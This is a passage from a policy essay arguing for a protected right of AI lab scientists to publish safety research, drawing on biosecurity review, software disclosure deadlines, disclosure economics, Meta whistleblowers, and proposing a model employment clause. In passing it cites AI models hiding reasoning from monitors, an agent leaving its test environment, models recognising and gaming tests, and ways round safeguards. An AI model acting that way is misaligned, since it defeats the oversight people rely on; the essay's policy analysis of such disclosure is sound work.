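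In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. But public health scientists needed those details to watch for dangerous strains, and officials could not find a lawful, workable way to share them only with those scientists. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

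The board met again in March and considered revised papers, which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed with the decision on Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

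The board could only advise, and the agency that had paid for the research also ran the board. Even so, the board gave reasons, the scientists could answer them, and it changed its mind when they supplied more evidence. The dispute delayed the papers until about six months after the first recommendation. It also showed that without a system for getting withheld details to the people who need them, the only options are full secrecy and full publication.

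The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is the closest thing to such a board for the labs' cryptography research. Anthropic gave several CIRG members the November results two weeks before publication, and the group's assessment came out on the same day as the papers. The group also urged labs to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent trying to break them. This information helps defenders choose an algorithm without giving attackers a method.

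Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that the cryptographers' review group has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. An Anthropic employee announced the group but said it was independent of the company. Its website did not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has formal authority. If the group depends on labs to send it findings, it cannot help a scientist whose employer sends nothing.

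### Publishing after a delay

Software security has a simpler way to limit a company's power over a hazardous finding, by setting deadlines. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives developers 90 days, then publishes even if they have done nothing. If the developer fixes the flaw in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update.

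The threat of publication seems to make developers fix flaws faster. In a 2010 study of software flaws, Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that disclosure made a developer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. It gives no technical details at first, so the public learns of a problem long before anyone can read how to exploit it.

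Project Zero applies its disclosure deadline to Google's own products, so Google already lets some employees publish flaws in them on a timetable that product managers do not control. Google could change this policy, and it covers only software bugs. Still, it weakens the claim that a firm needs a veto over what its staff publish to manage hazardous findings.

A 90-day deadline suits a flaw that engineers can repair in weeks. It would be too short for the December weaknesses, and perhaps for a method that defeats the safeguards of every leading model. Such findings need an exception, but the deadline would mean little if the lab could grant the exception itself. An outside expert with access to the full result could decide how much longer the method should stay secret, and review the decision as defences improve.

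The danger of spreading harmful knowledge is a sound objection to a right to publish everything at once. A scientist who had posted the December methods online the day she found them would have exposed people who had no quick way to protect themselves. It is not a sound objection to a right to publish a finding after a fixed delay, without the instructions if an independent judge agrees that they are too dangerous. With the failing safeguard, the lab could take 90 days to repair its product and keep the prompts out of the paper. To keep the failure itself out of the paper, the lab would have to convince someone with no stake in its sales.

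## Whether guaranteed publication would make labs stop studying their own risks

A right to publish after a delay protects only research that gets done, and a lab that cannot keep bad findings private might decide not to look for them. The scientist with the failing safeguard found the fault because her managers let her run the model for many hours. If they had expected a paper to follow, they might have given her other work, and nobody would know that the safeguard fails after six hours.

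People who object that guaranteed publication would discourage risk research may want safer models as much as defenders of publication rights do. The two sides disagree about how companies behave, and evidence can help settle that. A company that fears exposure can do less research, write less of it down, or show the results to fewer people. The objection depends mainly on companies doing less research. Writing less down also makes products less safe, because later teams cannot learn from unrecorded work. If a company only shows its results to fewer people, the public loses the paper but engineers can still fix the fault.

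### What economists expect a firm to do

Economists have studied the same problem for sellers who can test a product before selling it. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Matthews and Postlewaite assume that the test is free, that the seller can prove the result, and that buyers cannot see whether the seller has run it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, since testing would have cost it nothing. Even a seller with a mediocre result does better to reveal it, so sellers test and disclose. But if the law makes sellers disclose every test they run, silence means that the seller has not tested. Buyers then assume average quality, so the seller may prefer to skip the test, which leaves buyers knowing less than they would without the law.

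That result depends on tests being free. A serious AI safety study is expensive, and customers don't know which studies a lab could have run, so they learn little when it publishes nothing.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favourable to disclosure rules because he distinguished information that can raise a product's value from mere foreknowledge. Suppose a house is equally likely to be dry and worth 100 or damp and worth 60, so buyers pay 80 for one that nobody has surveyed. An owner who must disclose survey results gains nothing from a survey that only reveals the damp, because he still gets 80 on average. If finding the damp early lets him cure it for 10, the damp house is worth 90 to him after paying for the repair, his average rises to 95, and he will pay up to 15 for the survey, which is exactly its value to society. An owner who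 may hide bad results will also pay for surveys just to advertise the good ones. Some of the research that a disclosure rule discourages may therefore have no social value.

Shavell's conclusion that mandatory disclosure gives the best result weakens if a homeowner already suspects damp. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, it no longer holds when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Frontier labs are usually in that position, because engineers notice odd behaviour long before anyone designs a study of it.

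*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) has the model closest to the labs' situation. Each firm sells a different product without knowing how much harm the product will do. The firm can find out at a cost, which varies from firm to firm, and can prove the result to buyers. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not whether a particular firm has studied its own. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals a result only if the harm is lower than buyers expect from a silent firm. Buyers expect more harm from silent firms, but less than they would if all of them were hiding bad results, because they can't tell those firms from the ones that never studied their products.

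An example with invented numbers shows how guaranteed publication affects research. Suppose a firm's sales equal 10 minus its price minus the harm buyers expect, and production costs nothing. Its highest possible profit is then (10 − *expected harm*)² / 4. The actual harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6.

- **If firms must disclose,** a firm that studies its product earns 16 or 4, an average of 10. A firm that doesn't look earns 9, because buyers expect a harm of 4. The study is worth 1.
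- **If firms may keep quiet,** suppose 40 of every 100 study their products. Half of those find a harm of 6 and hide it, so the 80 silent firms include 20 with something to hide. Buyers expect a harm of 4.5 from a silent firm, which earns about 7.6. A firm that studies its product earns 16 or 7.6, an average of 11.8, so the study is worth about 4.2.

In this example, a study is worth 4.2 to a firm that has no duty to disclose the results and 1 to a firm that does, so more firms will pay for it without the duty. On Polinsky and Shavell's measure, the study is worth 2 to society, so firms do too little research under the duty and too much without it. Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule could be better overall, and found no simple condition that decides which.

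The model only partly supports the objection that guaranteed publication would discourage research on risks. Firms that must disclose still do some research, because they use the results to set prices. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure also become equivalent if the firm must compensate everyone its product harms, whether or not it was careless, since buyers then have no reason to care about the risk. However, no lab could pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of a break-in by an AI agent may never have been the lab's customers. The model also leaves out repairs, although labs study safeguards mainly to fix them.

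### An example with repairs

The next example includes repairs, again with invented numbers. A study costs the lab 1 and has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault quietly is worth 6 to the lab, because it avoids later accidents and complaints. Publishing the fault costs the lab 8 in lost sales and bad headlines.

Without a duty to publish, the study is worth 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 to the lab, so the lab runs it. With the duty, the study is worth 0.3 × (6 − 8) − 1 = −1.6, so the lab skips it. Suppose the government then fines labs 2 for failing to test. Running the study still loses 1.6, but skipping it loses 2, so the lab runs the study, fixes any fault it finds and publishes the results.

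The result is sensitive to the numbers, as the table shows.

| What changes | Value of the study to the lab | Does the lab run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the lab may keep the fault private | 0.8 | Yes |
| The lab must publish | −1.6 | No |
| The lab must publish and pays 2 if it doesn't test | −1.6, against −2 for not testing | Yes |
| The lab must publish, but after a repair and without the instructions, so publication costs 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
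| The lab must publish, and the fix is worth 12 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The lab must publish, and customers reward each clean result with 2.5 | 0.15 | Yes |

The fix could well be worth more than 6 if the fault might let a model escape its developer's control. A duty to publish would also make clean results more valuable, because customers could trust a lab that could not hide bad ones. But a fine works only if the regulator notices that a study is missing. If it notices half of the missing studies, a fine of 2 costs the lab 1 on average, which is too little to change its decision. The fine would have to exceed 3.2.

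A protected right to publish is also weaker than a duty to publish, because the scientist may decide not to. With the original numbers, the lab still runs the study if it thinks the chance of a paper is below one third. Many results would stay unpublished, as many from university clinical trials do. A right would therefore discourage research less than a duty would, but it would also inform the public less.

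### Duties to test

Polinsky and Shavell point out that disclosure rules would not discourage research if governments could control perfectly what firms study. They give examples of how far real rules fall short of this. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

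An AI testing rule could easily have the same gap. If a regulator required labs to test every safeguard for five hours, a safeguard that fails after six would pass. Regulators can update a test once someone discovers a new kind of failure, but that person is usually a scientist following up something odd, and regulators can't fine a lab for lacking that curiosity.

California's frontier AI law lets companies decide which tests to run. An outside evaluator with employee-like access could choose some of the tests, so a lab could no longer avoid a result by not looking for it. Fines could then be limited to labs that skip the standard tests for known dangers, because a regulator can tell whether a lab ran them.

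### Facebook after the emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether emotions spread online. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Researchers from Facebook and academia published the result in 2014, and many people were angry that Facebook had experimented on users without asking them.

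Some scientists predicted at the time that the anger would make companies secretive. *Nature* ran a commentary titled *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014). The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in a blog post that Facebook was one of the few such companies to publish any of these results, and that this would probably change (Yarkoni, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*).

Facebook responded that October with a stricter review of research on emotions and on specific groups of people, according to Fortune (2014). Bloomberg's *If You’re a Facebook User, You’re Also a Research Subject* (2018) reported that the reviewers included policy and public relations staff but no outside expert. By then the company listed more than 470 published papers, so it had not stopped publishing, but the list doesn't show how many more would have appeared without the outcry.

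The Facebook episode is fairly good evidence that companies publicized less of their research, but poor evidence that they did less of it. According to "Emotional Contagion", a chapter in the digital research methods textbook *Bit by Bit*, some critics think companies kept running such experiments and stopped talking about them. The episode is also an imperfect test of the objection, because people complained about how Facebook had treated its users, whereas safety papers usually upset people because of their findings.

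Facebook later accepted studies that it could not veto. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, it agreed to let scholars use its data on elections and publish whatever they found. The data arrived late, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, which it called an error. For the 2020 US election, it let a team of outside academics run experiments on its platforms and have the final say over the papers, the first of which appeared in 2023. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission" because the academics depended on the company's staff for the data and the workflow. Guaranteeing publication did not stop Facebook from studying itself, but the company kept control over what the researchers could see.

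### Meta after the Haugen disclosures

Meta, Facebook's parent company, provides the best evidence for the objection. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress internal research on how its products affected teenagers' mental health. In September 2025 two of six whistleblowers told a Senate subcommittee how Meta had reacted.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes how lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage of sensitive research at Meta. Sattizahn had found that 44 percent of users of Meta's virtual-reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta later removed questions about psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He said it also told him to present the harms as an industry-wide problem, and had staff erase evidence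 that adults had solicited children in Germany.

Cayce Savage, who led the research on young users of the headsets, testified that Meta had told her not to investigate what harms children were experiencing, so she could not tell the senators how common those harms were (Savage, 2025, *Statement of Cayce Savage*). She read public app reviews instead. In written answers to senators, she added that Meta had formally approved Project Horton, her proposed study of how to establish users' ages, but did not carry it out (Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*).

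According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a Meta spokeswoman called the claims "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. Meta also said that its lawyers only advise researchers, that managers had dropped Project Horton because other age checks were under way, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children without a parent's consent. Savage replied that the mother had agreed to the German interview and that the team had not interviewed the younger child. Sattizahn said the whistleblowers had never alleged a complete ban on research.

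The figure of 180 approved studies is inconclusive. Savage objected that Meta could approve a study without running it, and the count doesn't show which questions the researchers could ask. But the figure is consistent with the whistleblowers' account, since Sattizahn kept doing research on users' safety. If their account is right, Meta did less research on children, recorded less about the harms it found, and showed the results to fewer of its own staff.

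The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) offers some independent support. It concerns four internal chats from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. One chat described efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk of lawsuits. The judge found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on improper advice. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

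A federal court in California read the same chats and ruled for Meta, largely because earlier versions of the research documents had survived (Berman 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It also found that in one case the proposed changes were never made. But the court was deciding whether Meta had destroyed evidence. The chilling objection concerns whether Meta made a study smaller, which it could have done while keeping every draft.

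A leak and the lawsuits that followed frightened Meta, whose researchers had no right to publish. A protected right to publish would be easier on the company, which would see the paper in advance and could print a reply beside it. But lawyers could quote a published paper in court as easily as a leaked one, so a publication right would probably increase the pressure on labs to stop studying their own risks. It is unclear whether protection from penalties could offset that pressure.

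### Environmental audits and aviation reports

American states have tried protecting companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. Oregon passed the first of these laws in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some of the laws make a company's audit report privileged, which keeps it out of court. Others give immunity from penalties for violations that the company reports and corrects.

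If fear of exposure had kept companies from auditing themselves, they should have audited more once laws made their reports secret. But in 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the laws had affected how much companies audited. A 1995 Price Waterhouse survey may explain why, since more than 90 percent of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

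Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or had immunity for what they reported. The audit laws are thus weak evidence that exposure reduces research, and better evidence that the threat of punishment makes companies report less to the authorities. However, AI safety scientists may not know what they are looking for, whereas environmental auditors check for compliance with known legal requirements.

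Aviation has had great success with a related idea. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

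Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA around 100,000 safety reports a year. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme led people to record more and share it more widely. It doesn't show whether airlines do more or less research, because the reports describe events that people happened to witness.

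A similar scheme for AI would work better for incidents than for studies, and it would be much harder to keep anonymous. Any of hundreds of airlines could have reported an engine fault, but only a few companies could have reported a frontier model breaking out of a test.

### Ways round the right

A lab that disliked the right could keep doing the research but avoid having to publish it. It might call a safety study a product quality test, or stop the work just before anyone wrote a conclusion. Sattizahn says Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

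Labs could also use lawyers to keep risk research confidential. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the D.C. case, quotes a Los Angeles court's ruling that attorney-client privilege covers advice on the direction of research and whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys or hides evidence. The Chamber adds that lawyers routinely warn staff about what they put in writing, and cites a guide titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. D.C.'s highest court declined in July 2026 to overturn the order against Meta (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*), so American courts still disagree about how far the privilege goes.

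In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. A lab could keep its lawyer's opinion of a failing safeguard secret, but telling the lawyer about the failure would not make the failure itself privileged. A publication rule could state this limit and require labs to keep the earlier versions of any report that lawyers have edited.

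A lab might also employ fewer safety scientists. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the publication right was the reason, because labs already cut safety teams without one, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. But the lab needs these scientists, because customers want models that follow instructions, and California and the EU require risk assessments. The lab would be more tempted to keep the scientists and give the tests that might produce embarrassing results to product engineers, who might not have the right to publish.

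### Scientists who want to publish

Labs also need to recruit scientists, some of whom will refuse to join a lab that forbids them to publish. This gives labs a reason to allow publication, but with the example's numbers it is too weak to cancel the chilling effect. A lab that had to publish would need to save more than 2.4 on a study that costs only 1 to be as well off as a lab that kept its faults private. If delay and careful editing reduced the cost of publication to 2, the gap would shrink to 0.6. A pay discount of about 17 percent, like the one Stern found among biologists, would still close less than a third of it.

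Publication rights may also affect which questions scientists choose to study. In 2018 Facebook kept the right to veto or edit papers by academics who used its data. None of the professors Bloomberg interviewed knew of a paper it had blocked. But Dean Eckles of MIT, a former Facebook data scientist, said that researchers without a guaranteed right to publish inevitably shy away from potentially critical work. They drop those projects before the company has anything to veto. Guaranteed publication may make managers avoid risky questions, but a veto gives scientists a reason to avoid them too. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at a frontier lab.

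## Which findings a protected right would cover

Many objections to a protected publication right apply to a broad version of it. A right to publish anything that a scientist considers relevant to safety could expose trade secrets and working attacks. A right limited to proof of imminent mass death would barely burden the labs, but it would also let researchers publish almost no additional papers. Part of the dispute is about wording, because people on each side often have different drafts in mind.

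A finding has a good claim to protection if people outside the lab need it to protect themselves or repair their own models, if they can't easily discover it themselves, and if a scientist can report it without revealing what the lab may fairly keep secret. A good definition would cover every paper that meets these three conditions and no others.

### Five ways to define a qualifying finding

Defining the right by a list of subjects, such as deception, loss of control and failing safeguards, could protect too much or too little. A broad subject like "how AI systems fail" also covers a chatbot that books the wrong flight, and "how to make AI do what people want" covers much of the work that goes into a commercial product. A narrow list leaves out dangers its drafters did not foresee. Strauss and colleagues found no company or university papers on people forming relationships with chatbots,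 so a list based on the research of the time might well have missed that subject.

Whistleblower laws usually decide which disclosures to protect by how severe the danger is. Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* calls the "substantial and specific" danger test the defining feature of Senator Grassley's federal bill. That test works for a report to an official who can investigate, but it works poorly for publication, because scientists learn how serious a result is partly by publishing it and letting others check. A severity rule excludes small effects and remedies. It also protects speculative papers that describe frightening scenarios, since a scientist with a modest result has a reason to present it as a step towards catastrophe.

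A lab could instead protect whatever its safety team writes. This rule would be easy to administer, but it would also protect a safety researcher's paper on a method that mainly makes models more capable. It would not protect a product engineer who notices that an agent has left its test environment, contractors who test models, or people like Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training. The lab also decides who is on the safety team, so it could assign tests that might embarrass it to people outside the team.

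A rule based on evidence would protect any result that another expert could check. It would exclude rumours, which should reassure managers who have to answer for errors, but it would cover a careful experiment on how to train a model twice as fast. It could also exclude one-off events, such as a model's escape that nobody can repeat because engineers have fixed the vulnerability. If the rule required established methods, it would exclude much of the newest research. Cotra notes that labs report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A fairer rule would require researchers to explain what they did, how many trials they ran and what else might account for the result.

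Finally, the right could take effect at an event, such as a model's release. A hospital could then read what the lab's scientists knew about the product it was buying. But the rule would protect publication of a working attack on the day millions of people start using the model, and it would not cover findings about models the lab keeps for its own use. Managers could also delay a paper by delaying the release.

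Under a good clause, the subject and the evidence would decide whether a finding qualifies, and the severity of the danger would affect how much detail the scientist may publish and when. Any deadline would run from the day she submits a draft, because managers cannot control that date. Her job title would not matter as long as she took part in the work.

### When safety research makes models more useful

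Any definition of the protected findings by subject has to separate safety from capability (how well a model performs tasks in general), but today's chatbots depend on a method that belongs to both categories.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a project, run by OpenAI's Alignment team, that applied it to GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often ignored what the user had asked for or made things up. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained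 a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the answer had to come from a text supplied by the user, the new models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful.

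The paper both reported progress on safety and explained how to build a product that people liked much more. Within nine months OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it trained in nearly the same way. AI researchers still argue about whether the early work did more good than harm. Its defenders say nobody could study the harder problems of control without a basic method that worked, and that companies would have developed one anyway. Critics say it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so helped start a race.

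*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests testing such cases by measuring how much a method advances a specific safety goal and how much it improves general capability. A method that advances the safety goal with little gain in general capability clearly counts as safety research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a statistic. It combines the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then measures how closely the models' scores on well-known safety tests follow that capability score. It treats a correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5 percent. Two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences correlated with capability at 78.7 and 62.1 percent, so a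 lab could raise its score on either by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

A publication clause could borrow the 40 percent line. A paper would not qualify if its only evidence of a safety gain were a higher score on a test that mostly tracks capability. This would keep out some relabelled product work, but it wouldn't settle most disputes. The statistic needs scores from dozens of models, while most safety findings are about one model's behaviour. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tests would track capability, so nobody could draw up the list by intuition. Their main comparison covered models that already had some training in following instructions, so it could not show what that training had added. Ouyang and colleagues' small model beat one more than 100 times its size, which suggests that the training added a lot.

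Scientists can also judge their own papers. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to read and steer a model's internal states, includes a questionnaire on how the work affects the balance between safety and capability. The researchers answered that it "mainly improves transparency and control", but conceded that it might make people less worried about deceptive models and so encourage developers to race. That answer was candid, but a scientist who wants to publish and a manager who wants to refuse each have a reason to slant the assessment their way, so someone else has to decide the close cases.

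Many of those cases would be easier if labs could publish a result before the method behind it. OpenAI could have let its scientists report that a new kind of training halved the rate of invented answers, and withheld the training details for some months. But other labs can't use a method they can't reproduce, so the delay needs a limit.

### A line between science and product

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard contract for universities that work with companies on machine learning, which draws a different line between what scientists may publish and what the company may keep. The proposal grew out of a 2024 project in which a university team wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of bargaining transcripts from an online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged drafts of an agreement for months, and an early draft gave the company ownership of all the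 results and reports.

The scientists helped end the deadlock by writing a definition of "the Science." It covers equations, model designs, descriptions of algorithms, charts that contain no company data, and models that are untrained or trained only on public or simulated data. The university may publish all of it, and the company may not claim that it is confidential. Any model trained on the company's private data belongs to the company, but the university may test that model and publish the results. The company gets 30 days to check a paper for leaked data and may ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contains something patentable.

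Bergemann and colleagues say that technology companies already apply this boundary to their own researchers. They cite AlphaGo, GPT-3 and PaLM, for which DeepMind, OpenAI and Google published the methods but kept the trained models. That is true of those papers but out of date for frontier labs. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, and DeepMind later began to delay papers on generative AI. The proposal assumes that the science alone gives a company no competitive advantage. That may be true of a marketplace whose advantage lies in its private transcripts, but a rival lab has its own data and computers, so it can use a better design immediately, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer.

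Safety findings need almost the opposite rule. The public can do without a frontier model's design and training code, but it needs to know how the trained model behaves. The university's right to test a trained model and publish the results is therefore the part of the contract that transfers best. A lab could keep its designs, code and weights secret while its scientists reported what the model did.

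Lab researchers don't have a university's bargaining power. A university can walk away from a project before it signs, but an employee signs before she has found anything, and the company normally owns her work from the start. Staff would get such terms only if the lab offered them to everyone or the law required it. But labs could easily copy the way the university contract was drafted. Scientists helped write the definition, which listed what counted, and both sides agreed on it in advance. Korbak and colleagues complained that their dismissals had left everyone at OpenAI "guessing where the line is", and a written list would make the line much clearer.

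### Six findings

The table applies each definition separately to six findings that a lab's staff might plausibly make. The last column gives the outcome a good rule would reach.

| Finding | Subject | Severity | Job | Evidence | Event (release) | What a good rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides its reasoning from a monitor | Yes | Perhaps | If safety staff found it | Yes | After release | The finding, without the monitor's inner workings |
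| A training method reduces the hiding and also raises capability | Disputed | No | If safety staff developed it | Yes | After release | The result now and the recipe later |
| An agent left its test environment | Yes | Probably | Often not | Disputed, if it happened once | After release | The account, without unfixed security flaws |
| A forecast of job losses | No | No | No | Disputed | No | Nothing |
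| A way round a safeguard that still works | Yes | If the safeguard prevents serious harm | If safety staff found it | Yes | Yes, at once | That the safeguard fails and how badly; the method later |
| A study that found no problem | Yes | No | If safety staff ran it | Yes, if the test could have found one | After release | All of it |

The hidden reasoning example has a close real counterpart. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes concerns that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor for misbehaviour. Korbak had been working on the cause before OpenAI fired him. Customers and other labs need to know at once that monitoring has become less reliable. The cause may lie in how OpenAI trains its models, which is a trade secret, but other labs need to know it to avoid making the same mistake. A clause should treat the cause like a recipe and let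 the lab delay its publication for a limited time.

Defining protected findings by severity does the most damage when the finding is a way to bypass a safeguard. The more harm the attack could cause, the more clearly the paper qualifies, so the rule gives the strongest protection to the papers that most need editing.

The forecast of job losses is the hardest to leave out. OpenAI's economists complained of pressure over findings like this, and most people would probably care more about their jobs than about a monitor. But lawmakers have tended to treat job losses separately from safety. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft federal bill that would require safety audits and incident reports, and would also make companies report when AI is a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs. Outside economists can also study employment with public data, though they lack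 the labs' records of how customers use AI. And if "harm" included layoffs, it would be hard to exclude copyright, elections and electricity bills, and the right would end up covering almost anything that embarrassed the company. If the forecast is left out, the economists would need some other protection.

### Studies that find no problem

A right that covered only alarming results would give the public a distorted picture. Suppose 20 teams each test a harmless change to a model, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team raises an alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one team did and only that team could publish, readers would see evidence of a danger that did not exist, without the other 19 results they need to judge it.

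Null results also help other scientists avoid repeating tests that found nothing, and they help the lab, whose good news is more believable when its staff are free to publish bad news. A manager has little reason to block a clean result out of embarrassment, but may still block it because it reveals which model the lab is testing. A right to publish would remove that veto, but it would not help if the scientist never writes up the result.

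The clause should protect a null result only if the paper gives the number of runs, the smallest failure rate the test could reliably detect, and any sign that the model recognised the test. A scientist who runs a model 300 times and sees no failure can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 percent of runs. But a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would escape her test about 74 percent of the time, and it would appear about 1,000 times a day in a product that customers ran a million times a day. The model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Korbak and colleagues describe Balesni as one of the first people to notice that AI systems had begun to do this.

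### A model clause

A lab could put the following terms into its employment contracts, or a legislature could require them.

1. A current or former employee or contractor may publish, under her own name, research she took part in that shows how one of the company's AI systems could injure people, help with serious crime, escape control or get round a safeguard, or how to prevent this. The right also covers tests that looked for such a problem and found none. The paper must describe the method, the number of trials and the main uncertainties.
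2. The paper must leave out instructions that would substantially help someone cause harm, personal data, unfixed security flaws, details of the company's own defences, and trade secrets that readers do not need in order to understand the finding. The company may not remove the fact that a problem exists, how serious it is or which model has it.
3. The company has 30 days to object in writing, and must name the passage and the reason. It may delay the paper for up to 90 days from receiving the draft while it repairs a fault or protects a recipe. If it misses the 30-day deadline, the scientist may publish.
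4. Either side may take an objection to three outside experts, who decide within 30 days. Only they may extend a delay beyond 90 days, and they must review each extension every 90 days.
5. The company may not dismiss, demote or sue the scientist, cancel her shares or cut off her access to models because she used this right. If it takes any of these steps within a year, it must prove that it would have done so anyway. No confidentiality or non-disparagement term overrides this clause.
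6. A scientist loses protection if she knowingly publishes excluded material, invents results, publishes early or trades shares on the finding. Honest mistakes do not count. A company that objects in bad faith pays her costs, and the experts publish a yearly count of such objections.

This scope addresses the complaint that a publication right has no limits. It also prevents a scientist from publishing colleagues' work that she had no part in. A colleague who took part but disagrees with the paper can leave her name off it and publish a comment.

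The exclusions answer the objections about dangerous knowledge, privacy and property, but they will affect some subjects far more than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that research on understanding a model's internal computations is relatively safe to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Because a company may not remove the problem itself, it could not withhold a failure as a trade secret. With the failing safeguard, the company could cut the prompts and the design but would have to leave in the six hours and the model's name.

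The deadline gives managers time to correct errors, fix the fault and prepare a reply, which is most of what accountability requires. It also gives the lab a short lead over rivals, but publishing would still put the lab at a competitive disadvantage, so the clause would work better if every large lab had to adopt it.

The experts have to be independent of both sides. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) offers a model. Apollo accepts no work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. The second rule would disqualify many of the best-informed candidates, because former lab staff often still own shares. The company and the scientist could each pick one expert from a standing list, and those two could pick the third. Every lab would pay an annual fee to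 fund the experts, so their income would not depend on any one case.

The 2024 open letter on the right to warn instead asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other processes had failed. A scientist who relied on that would have to guess whether a court would agree that those processes had failed, whereas under the clause a missed deadline is enough to establish it.

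Protection from retaliation answers the argument that the scientist signed away her freedom, because her contract now preserves it. The terms it overrides can be very broad. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, covered even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold 2025). A lab that could not dismiss a scientist might still end her research by closing her account, so the right also protects her access to models. This protection adapts an idea in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which asks companies to promise outside testers that their accounts won't be suspended and that good-faith research will have legal protection if it follows the rules for disclosing flaws.

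The clause would probably not have protected Korbak, Wang and Balesni directly, because neither side's account of the dispute involves a paper. According to NPR, they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company says they mishandled sensitive information. If one of them had used the right in the previous year, OpenAI would have had to prove its reasons, which it has not done in public.

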